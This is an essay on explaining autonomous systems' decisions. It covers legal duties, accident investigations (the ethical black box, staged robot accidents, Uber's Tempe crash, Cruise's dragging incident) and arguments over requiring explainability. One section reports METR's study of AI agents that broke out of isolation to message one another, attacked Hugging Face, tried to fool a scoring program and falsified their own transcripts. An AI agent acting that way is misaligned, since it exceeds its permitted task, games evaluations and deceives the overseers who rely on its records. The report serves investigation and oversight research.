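None of this obliges the manufacturer to give a rationale. It could win by showing that the cyclist hit a pothole, without explaining the crossing. The manufacturer also doesn't have to settle the ethical basis of the shuttle's actions, although a court deciding whether the shuttle was as safe as people are entitled to expect will be judging something close to it.

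### The duties compared

| Source of the duty | Who explains to whom | When | Rationale, location or ethical basis | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle regulation | Manufacturer to approval authority | Before sale | Rationale and ethical basis of the design | Test results must match the description |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Manufacturer to approval authority | Before sale, with reports in service | Mainly the ethical basis, as acceptable risk | Evidence must support the claims |
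| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) no. 4 | Vehicle to supervisor | Before the manoeuvre | Data about the situation, without reasons | Not specified |
| EASA concept papers (guidance) | Company to authority, system to user | Before approval, during use and afterwards | Rationale | Explanations should be valid |
| UK nuclear site licence | Site operator to regulator | Before the activity | Rationale of the design and acceptable risk | Safety case should be accurate |
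| US Directive 3000.09 | Developers to senior officials, weapon to operator | Before fielding and during use | Status, with limits on time and area | Not specified for explanations |
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Provider to deployer, system to overseer | Before and during use | Partial rationale, with logs that may help locate a fault | Not defined |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | On request, after the decision | Rationale | Not defined |
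| Data protection law after C-203/22 | Company to affected person | On request | Rationale | Procedure "actually applied" |
| Product Liability Directive | Defendant to court and claimant | During a claim | Whatever the relevant evidence contains | For the court to judge |

The table leaves out the data-recording rules, which contain most of the legal requirements about location. These rules require companies to keep data that someone else can use to build an explanation. Voluntary standards such as IEEE 7001 can fill some of the gaps if a contract refers to them.

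### What operators can ask of manufacturers

An operator has to answer for a system that somebody else designed, so it needs explanations from the manufacturer. The EU's vehicle regulation entitles the operator to a manual with a functional description of the driving system, its restrictions and instructions for failures. In Germany, the manufacturer must also offer training that covers how the vehicle works and what its supervisor has to do. Both explain the system in general, so the manual may not help the operator answer a passenger who asks why the vehicle braked hard the day before.

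The shuttle's operating company can get more by contract. It could require the manufacturer to retrieve the planner's stored reasons after any injury, including falls without a collision, and to deliver them with the images and software version within three days. It could also require the manufacturer to re-run the decision with the cyclist removed and disclose the result, even if it contradicts the first explanation. A national bus company that orders two thousand shuttles probably has the bargaining power to get such terms, but a small city with six may not.

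The nuclear operator has a stronger position, because it can't use the rover without a safety case and can refuse to buy a machine whose supplier won't help write one. If the supplier wants to protect its source code, the two could agree to have an independent assessor examine the code and give the operator the findings it needs, including any conditions under which the rover's explanations are unreliable.

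## What accident investigations could and could not explain

After the cyclist's fall, an investigator might have the shuttle's log, the bakery's video, a damaged bicycle and two people who disagree about what happened. To explain the fall, she has to work out which events took place and which caused the others. Air and rail investigators have done this for decades, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts their methods to robots.

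Investigators gather information, establish the facts, draw conclusions and recommend changes. To establish causes, Winfield and colleagues use *why-because analysis*. The team lists the relevant events, including "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. It then applies a counterfactual test, linking one event to another only if the second would not have happened without the first. If the cyclist hit a pothole and would have fallen even with the shuttle waiting behind the van, the shuttle's crossing did not cause her fall, even though it was illegal.

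In a fictional worked example, Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's log shows that it kept losing its connection to the flat's sensors, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked for help aloud because of the lost connection. The log has no entry for the fall. A cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Without her account, they would have known that the sensors were faulty but not why.

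### The robot as a witness

In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues propose a system that lets investigators question a robot's stored records in conversation. In their invented example, a robot arm has injured someone. In answer to questions, the system reports that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29 and that there were unusual forces on the arm at 10:34. This is much quicker than searching a log, but the answers come from a language model, and Kunze and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that it reasons properly from the records it retrieves.

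Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, warn investigators not to accept a robot's account uncritically, because its manufacturer may have designed the reporting function for another purpose. For example, a carmaker might limit its liability by setting a drowsiness alarm to go off at the slightest sign of tiredness, and a court could later treat the alarm as evidence that the driver was falling asleep. Judges may also trust a machine more than a person because they assume it can't lie or misremember. Challenging its account takes an expert on that particular model, who may work for the company being sued.

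Witnesses can also mislead investigators. According to Salvini and colleagues, they tend to describe social robots as they would people or animals, for instance as shy. A witness who says that the shuttle "got impatient" behind the van is guessing at its rationale, so the investigator should ask what she saw it do.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the *ethical black box* in 2017 as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It stores time-stamped data from the sensors, the commands sent to the motors, what the motors did, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them.

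The name "ethical black box" is misleading, because the box doesn't make or judge ethical decisions. Winfield and colleagues call it ethical "because it would be unethical not to have one". An early proposal, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), gave it a role closer to its name. The box would record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component responsible for ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out why the robot had made a wrong decision.

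*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, and a second tracks what is stored. The rest contain operational data, and the newest overwrite the oldest when the store is full. These have fields for camera pictures, sound, battery level, motor positions, and a decision with its reason. However, nearly all the fields are optional, so a box could meet the draft standard without storing any decisions. Apart from the header, an operational record must contain only the time on the robot's own clock and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data.

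Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues point out that this conflicts with explainability, because a robot that used its own recorder to answer "why did you just do that?" would break the rule. After an accident, investigators can easily avoid this conflict by copying the records and querying the copy.

### Three staged accidents

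RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested the box in three mock investigations. In July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with the humanoid robot Pepper as a care robot. Two investigators examined the scene, the witnesses and the logs, and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, investigators used testimony and the box to trace the misbehaviour of a toy robot dog that had distressed a girl. The scenario included a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour.

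The third exercise, in February 2024, has the most detailed published account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift. His supervisor, Mike, falls during a scuffle and accuses Paul of pushing him with the frame's extra strength. Later, while Paul is working alone, a box falls on his face, and he says the frame stopped him from protecting himself.

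The investigators explained the second accident with high confidence. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which they took as proof that the frame had lost power. They had much less success with the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault that day had stopped the box from recording data from the sensors on his muscles. The box also took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove even without the fault.

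The zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed, because the box did not regularly record a "heartbeat", an entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous", but they also report a recommendation from the debriefing to add this entry. The organisers knew that the frame had lost power because they had planned the disconnection, whereas a real investigator would have had to check the battery and wiring.

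In the debriefing, the investigators also thought that they would have asked witnesses better questions if they had read the log first. But they saw a danger in doing so, because a log is persuasive and incomplete. One solution would be to have one investigator take open-ended statements while another studies the data, and then to interview the witnesses again.

These exercises are a good test of the procedure because the organisers can compare the investigators' conclusions with what they staged. They are a weaker test of whether investigators can explain autonomous decisions, because Pepper followed a predefined behaviour and the exoskeleton mostly follows its wearer. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to explain a choice made by a learned system. Carl Macrae, the lead investigator in the exoskeleton exercise, had also helped to write the framework he was testing.

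### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle's software had logged how it classified her and where it expected her to go:

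| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in its way | Continued at about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane, or stationary | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
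| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in its lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In its lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In its lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 63 km/h.

The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a history of positions, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

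Another design decision explains why the vehicle did not brake hard once it recognised the danger. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said this was to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If braking at the limit still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

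The log makes it possible to estimate the effect of Uber's braking limit. The recorded speeds put the vehicle about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. At 19.3 metres per second, it needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27 metres to stop within Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The police calculated that the vehicle could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have cut the stopping distance to 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the vehicle would probably still have hit her, but with a delay of 0.3 seconds the impact speed would have been about 31 km/h, half the actual speed.

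#### What the other evidence added

The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the vehicle's tablet just before the crash. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Records from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the vehicle showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. The software gave her no warning when it began delaying braking, although Uber was relying on her at that moment.

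Uber supplied the driving system's data and a playback of the events. Investigators compared the vehicle's movements in Uber's data with data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules and found that the two agreed. The classifications had no such independent check, because only Uber's system had produced them.

Volvo, which built the car, also simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber's software had not switched it off. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate how well Volvo's system would have performed. Even so, why-because analysis requires this kind of counterfactual test, and the result supports including the decision to disable Volvo's system among the causes.

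The records showed very clearly where the system's actions occurred, both on the road and in the software. Investigators could also reconstruct much of the rationale by combining each stored label with a documented rule for acting on it. The labels themselves are harder to explain. The NTSB says the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which helps explain why the software never classified the woman crossing the road as one, but not why it alternated between "vehicle" and "other".

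The vehicle had stored no ethical basis for its action. Investigators found the relevant value judgements in Uber's design and in what the company told them. Uber had accepted a risk of braking too late to avoid braking unnecessarily, and had made a human operator the main safeguard. It had no formal safety plan and no safety division to examine that choice. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages, so its account of the cause could not serve as a legal judgement on whether the choice was justified.

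### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her at about 30 km/h and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. In January 2024, Cruise published a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

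Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the vehicle out of traffic after such a collision. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so it had no record of a person under the vehicle when the taxi set off.

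As in Tempe, the explanation for the manoeuvre combines a stored classification with a known design rule. The camera images show that the classification was wrong. The rule had a reasonable ethical basis, since a stopped taxi can endanger other road users. But that justified moving the taxi only if nobody was underneath, and the software did not establish this before pulling over.

Cruise had video of the dragging but did not mention the dragging in its early statements to the press or its first reports to the federal safety regulator. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Even a much better recorder would not have prevented this, so an injured person needs access to the record itself, or an investigator who has it.

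### Inferring motives from transcripts

Software agents leave a different kind of evidence, because many of them write out their reasoning as they work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

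Investigators could trace most of the activity to its source. To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

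To identify the agents' motives, the team had AI analysts label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the program that scored the test, for example in how it worked. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts, 44 were exploring opportunistically and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

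These figures are less precise than they look. An agent might want another's records to copy a solution or to learn how the scoring program had treated it, and METR says these motives were often hard to separate. The team did not have time to check the labels in detail, and a model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced it.

However, the messages support the general conclusion. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and for days before the attack, most of the messages were about ways to fool the scoring program. Both the agents' actions and their messages therefore fit an interest in that program. The agents also used the messages for a practical purpose among themselves, not to explain their conduct to an investigator.

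#### Agents that edit the evidence

Many agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the examples it found were small and obvious experiments. It found no transcript altered on a large scale, but it concedes that very successful tampering might leave no trace.

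Neither Uber's vehicle nor Cruise's taxi had a reason to alter its log. If an agent does have a reason, a one-way flow of data into the recorder is not enough to keep the log accurate, because the agent may be able to falsify the data before the recorder receives them. Engineers would have to record each command at a point the agent can't control and store that record where the agent can't access it.

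#### Who reads a thousand transcripts?

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious submission an innocent-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team could not rule out that the model had sometimes deliberately misled them. They checked by hand only samples of the more than a thousand pages of analysis it wrote.

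A different company's model would have been a better second reader, although it might have missed some of the same things. Investigators could also mix a few invented transcripts with known motives in with the real ones and measure how often the analysts identify those motives correctly.

The team could not run the most useful experiment because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. With access to the model, the team could have restarted agents from a point shortly before they joined the attack and given some of them the details of the scoring program. If those agents had then not joined, the stated motive would have been much more credible.

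#### Knowing that it was wrong

The transcripts contain more about right and wrong than the vehicles' logs do. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is an unusually direct record of how an agent dealt with a rule it recognised. It explains the decision but does not justify it, because neither an impossible task nor the behaviour of others gave the agent permission.

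Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. The written objection apparently influenced the decision, because it came beforehand and the agent cited it.

A search for agents that had considered alerting a human found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. A similar search found little sign of agents planning to hide from people, but this is weaker evidence because an agent could make such a plan without writing it down, and the AI analysts might have missed a written plan.

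The transcripts also start too late to show where the agents' tendencies came from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. METR's remit excluded earlier incidents during training. An agent could report its reasons for joining accurately without mentioning that training had rewarded similar conduct, just as Uber's log could not show why the company had chosen its braking limit.

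### The records that made the difference

| Case | Location | Rationale | Ethical basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton exercise | Time of the apparent power loss | A physical cause for the second accident, but an uncertain account of the first | Not examined | Muscle-sensor data and a heartbeat |
| Uber | Position, time and stage of the software | Stored labels combined with design rules | In the company's design choices | Why the labels kept changing |
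| Cruise | Position and the misclassified collision | A stored label combined with a design rule | In the design rule for moving out of traffic | Prompt and honest disclosure |
| OpenAI agents | Source of most messages, with approximate times | Stated motives, supported by conduct | Agents' own remarks about what they were allowed to do | A chance to re-run the main model |

To explain the manoeuvre in both road cases, investigators needed to learn from the vehicle what its software had determined at each moment, and from the company which rule turned that result into an action. If Uber had kept only video and speed data, investigators would have known that the vehicle failed to brake for a visible pedestrian, but they could easily have blamed its sensors.

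A shuttle controlled by an end-to-end network might keep neither a list of labels nor a written rule. An investigator would then depend on whatever reasoning the shuttle had written and on being able to re-run the network, so her position would be closer to METR's than to the NTSB's.

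## Whether explainability should be a condition of deployment

One response to shuttles whose decisions investigators can't explain is to keep them off the streets altogether, much as Article 36 would ban opaque weapons. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that can seriously injure people should operate only if someone can answer for the harm it does.
2. Nobody can answer for that harm without a true account of the action that caused it.
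3. For some systems, neither the machine nor its makers can supply a true account.
4. Therefore, nobody should deploy those systems.

"A true account" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means a record of what the shuttle did and where, premise 3 is false for any shuttle with a good data recorder. If it means the shuttle's full rationale, premise 3 is true of many networks, but premise 2 is much harder to defend.

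### Must someone answer for the harm?

There are practical reasons to want someone who can answer for a system's failures. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who find out what went wrong can reduce the chance of it happening again, and that people who expect to answer for a failure have an incentive to prevent it.

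A compensation fund could pay the cyclist's medical bills without anyone being held responsible for her fall. She would probably get the money sooner than through a lawsuit, but the payment wouldn't show the manufacturer what to repair or give it much reason to find out.

Some software agents could explain every step perfectly and still leave nobody who can be held responsible for their actions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or that someone may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies.

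The shuttle has the opposite problem, because so many people contributed to it. Omeiza and colleagues adopt a distinction under which people can share responsibility but not accountability, and they warn that a vehicle with many contributors can leave gaps. A city could address this by naming one company in the shuttle's licence that must answer first, regardless of who is at fault.

### Does answering require an explanation?

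*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the usual argument for premise 2. If an AI system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning to diagnose the problem and assign responsibility.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general duty to make AI explicable. He argues that the duty to explain should depend on the decision and its possible harm, not on what kind of entity makes it. For example, he expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly starts dancing, because only the hitting hurts somebody.

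One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identifies them 30 seconds faster than human operators on average, and with 93% accuracy against their 73%. Robbins thinks it can't cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. A rule that all AI must explain itself would ban the software anyway. (He may be too generous here. Operators could come to depend on the software and miss cases they would once have caught, a worry he mentions in a footnote.)

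Robbins's objection exempts very little of what a shuttle does from explanation. The shuttle needn't explain the cabin temperature, but almost any driving decision can injure someone. Robbins is stricter than premise 2 about such decisions, because he would not let machine learning make them at all. He sees a catch-22 in asking for explanations, because an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could program them directly without machine learning.

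The catch doesn't apply to driving. Most people know that an oncoming cyclist is a good reason to wait and a lamp post's shadow is a bad reason to brake. They can use this knowledge to reject a bad explanation, but an engineer can't use it to identify which patterns of pixels are cyclists. Learned perception is therefore useful even where everyone agrees on which reasons are acceptable.

Work on answerability suggests a reply to the rest of Robbins's objection. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible agents and justifies explainability by what they owe to the people affected. On this view, the operating company, not the shuttle, owes the cyclist an explanation. Robbins can accept that, since her injury creates the duty. But the company can't know in advance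 which crossing will injure someone, so before the service opens it needs the means to explain any of them, which in practice is a requirement on the whole system.

#### How much the company has to explain

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an answer, and it would be callous to tell them the accident had nothing to do with him. But he may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Kiener concludes that answerability is not the same as explainability. After an accident with an autonomous vehicle, he expects many people to be answerable, from software engineers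 to user interface designers.

The driver's short answer is enough only because everyone already knows he wasn't at fault. The cyclist and the shuttle company dispute who was at fault, so the company needs a true account detailed enough to show whether it took proper care. The account should cover what the shuttle detected, how much of the lane it could see, which tests it had passed, and whether the decision changes when engineers re-run it without the cyclist. The company could supply all of this without knowing why the network preferred passing to waiting. Premise 2 is plausible if it requires only this kind of account, but too strong if it requires the full rationale.

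The company will also have a better answer if it designed the vehicle to respond to the reasons of the people around it, as Suryana (2026) aims to do in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

A person who makes decisions based on a system's advice needs more explanation. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss a hiring manager, Herbert, whose software ranks an applicant called April last. They argue that Herbert can be responsible for rejecting her only if he has an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons he can weigh against his own. The same applies to a remote supervisor deciding whether to approve a crossing by the shuttle. Baum and his colleagues would often keep a person in this role, but nobody can fill it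 when the shuttle has half a second to brake.

A duty to explain can also backfire if the machine gives the explanation. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that people may blame a system that gives reasons for its decisions, and that this could obscure the responsibility of the humans involved. If the shuttle announces "I crossed because the van was parked", the cyclist may blame the shuttle. If she instead received a letter signed by the company's head of safety, she could direct her complaint to someone able to act on it.

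### Could engineers build an explainable system instead?

Post hoc methods can misstate why a network acted. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that engineers should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes uses and instead build interpretable ones, whose explanations are faithful because they are the model's own calculations. If she is right, premise 3 describes a choice companies made and could reverse.

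Rudin rejects the objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. In her best-known example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors, in parole and bail decisions. Using data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS learned three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on that data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

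In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models performed just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly.

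She offers a technical reason to expect more such cases. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them has a good chance of being simple enough to understand. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. This argument is a reason to search for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task.

#### From tables to camera images

A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike age or the number of past offences, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her evidence for images is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with typical parts from its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other clay-coloured sparrows. The network adds up these similarities to reach its decision, so the explanation matches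 how it actually decides. The network was also about as accurate as the black boxes from which the researchers derived it.

The researcher Theodoros Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black boxes were by far the most accurate models in medical imaging, although their advantage tended to be small on simpler datasets.

Naming a bird in a photo is much easier than driving. A shuttle has to follow many moving objects at once, predict where they will go and choose a path within a fraction of a second. Rudin reports no comparison of interpretable and opaque models for this task. Even if a network could show that part of the image resembled a bicycle wheel, that would not explain why the shuttle passed the van.

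Her evidence applies best to the planner of a modular shuttle, which works with distances, speeds and types of object. As with the rover, perception errors would remain hard to explain.

Even in a planner, simplicity can be dangerous. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of each additional rule. If λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose emergencies make up 0.5% of the shuttle's recorded moments. A rule that handled every emergency perfectly would reduce the error by half a point at most, so the algorithm would leave it out. Engineers could prevent this by counting a missed emergency as a thousand ordinary errors, but they would have to defend that number.

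Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both would force a shuttle maker to try an interpretable design before dismissing it, but would still allow an opaque shuttle that is actually safer than an interpretable one.

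### Is a good safety record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. But a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

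London would restrict opaque systems to specific tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate and reliable. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other expected benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. By the same reasoning, a city should license an opaque shuttle for a particular route if trials show that it injures fewer people there.

But a system's good record can depend on something nobody has noticed. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment and not the patient's condition. It could have done well wherever hospitals used the same machines and badly after they bought new ones. A shuttle's record could likewise depend on the cyclists on its route being slow. To address this, London recommends testing a system in varied conditions, discouraging uses outside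 them, and continuing to check its performance. This would catch many hidden dependencies, but some would be discovered only after someone got hurt.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. Likewise, the shuttle would prevent no injuries if passengers refused to board it. This is a fair point about adoption, but a convincing false explanation could persuade passengers to board just as well as a true one.

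*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. That distinction weakens London's analogy. Unlike a patient who takes lithium, the cyclist had not agreed to anything, and nobody was in a position to stop the shuttle as a doctor can stop a treatment.

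### Do people explain themselves any better?

If a bus driver had passed the van, she would probably have said that the lane looked clear, and most people would have accepted this, though she might have been rationalising. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard by comparison. People's stated reasons often don't match the processes behind their decisions, yet those reasons are good enough for most purposes. Zerilli and his co-authors would ask algorithms for the same kind of explanation, in everyday terms, rather than an account of their inner workings.

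In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. Human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas opaque AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals, so their hidden workings are harder to predict. Everyone knows roughly how bus drivers fail, for example when tired or looking at a phone. Few people would expect a driver to keep going mainly because she was already moving, as one driving model did in simulated tests. A software update could also change overnight how every shuttle in a city treats cyclists.

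For driving, safety is the weakest part of Hill's comparison, because human drivers injure many people. His point about stability is better, and a company can act on it. He allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and had been observed for a long time. A shuttle that has run the same software for years would then deserve less suspicion than one that gets a new network every month.

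There is also a practical reason to ask more of machines than of people. Engineers can re-run the shuttle's decision with the cyclist removed, which nobody can do with the bus driver's, so it makes sense to require engineers to run this test.

### Choosing between two shuttles

Suppose a city wants to replace its buses with a fleet of shuttles that will drive 10 million kilometres a year. It can buy an opaque model or one that stores a faithful rationale for each manoeuvre. Both have good data recorders. The rates below are invented:

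| | Serious injuries per million km | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque shuttle | 0.8 | 8 |
| Explainable shuttle | 1.2 | 12 |
| Existing buses with drivers | 2.0 | 20 |

The positions above lead to different choices. Cheon offers another in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. The city has to decide how much weight to give that duty. Suppose it would accept one additional serious injury a year in return for explanations. None of these writers sets a numerical threshold, so the last column is inferred from their arguments and the invented figures.

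| Position | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale as a strict condition | Explainable | No difference in risk would make it choose the opaque shuttle |
| Robbins | Explainable, with programmed rules for decisions that can injure | No stated difference in risk |
| Rudin's ban on black boxes that an interpretable model can match | Opaque allowed | The explainable shuttle's rate falls to 0.8 |
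| London | Opaque, once trials confirm the rates | Explanations prevent at least four serious injuries a year |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Opaque, if it can give reasons as good as a bus driver's | It can't give such reasons, or the gap closes |
| Hill | Explainable for now | The opaque software proves stable and safe over a long period |
| Cheon, with the city's limit of one injury | Opaque | The explainable shuttle's rate falls to 0.9 |

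In this case, the strict condition leads to four more serious injuries a year. If no manufacturer offers an explainable shuttle, the city would have to keep its buses, and there would be 20 injuries a year instead of eight. Someone who defends the condition would then have to convince the twelve additional people injured that explanations they may never ask for were worth it.

To estimate roughly how much Hill's worry matters, suppose a hidden fault in the opaque network could seriously injure 40 people before the city stopped the fleet, on top of the usual eight. If the chance of this in any year were 10 percentage points higher than for the explainable shuttle, it would add 0.10 × 40 = 4 expected injuries and cancel the opaque shuttle's advantage. If the chance were only one percentage point higher, it would add 0.4, and the opaque shuttle would still be safer.

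London's position could change if explanations helped engineers make repairs. Suppose engineers eliminate 15% of the explainable shuttle's remaining injuries each year because they can trace its faults, but only 5% of the opaque shuttle's. The explainable shuttle becomes safer in the fifth year, with 6.3 injuries against 6.5, but the cumulative totals don't become equal until the tenth year, at about 64 each. A city that replaces its fleet after eight years would therefore have had fewer injuries with the opaque model. The assumption may also be wrong, since engineers can retrain an opaque network on its failures without being able to explain them.

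#### Establishing the difference

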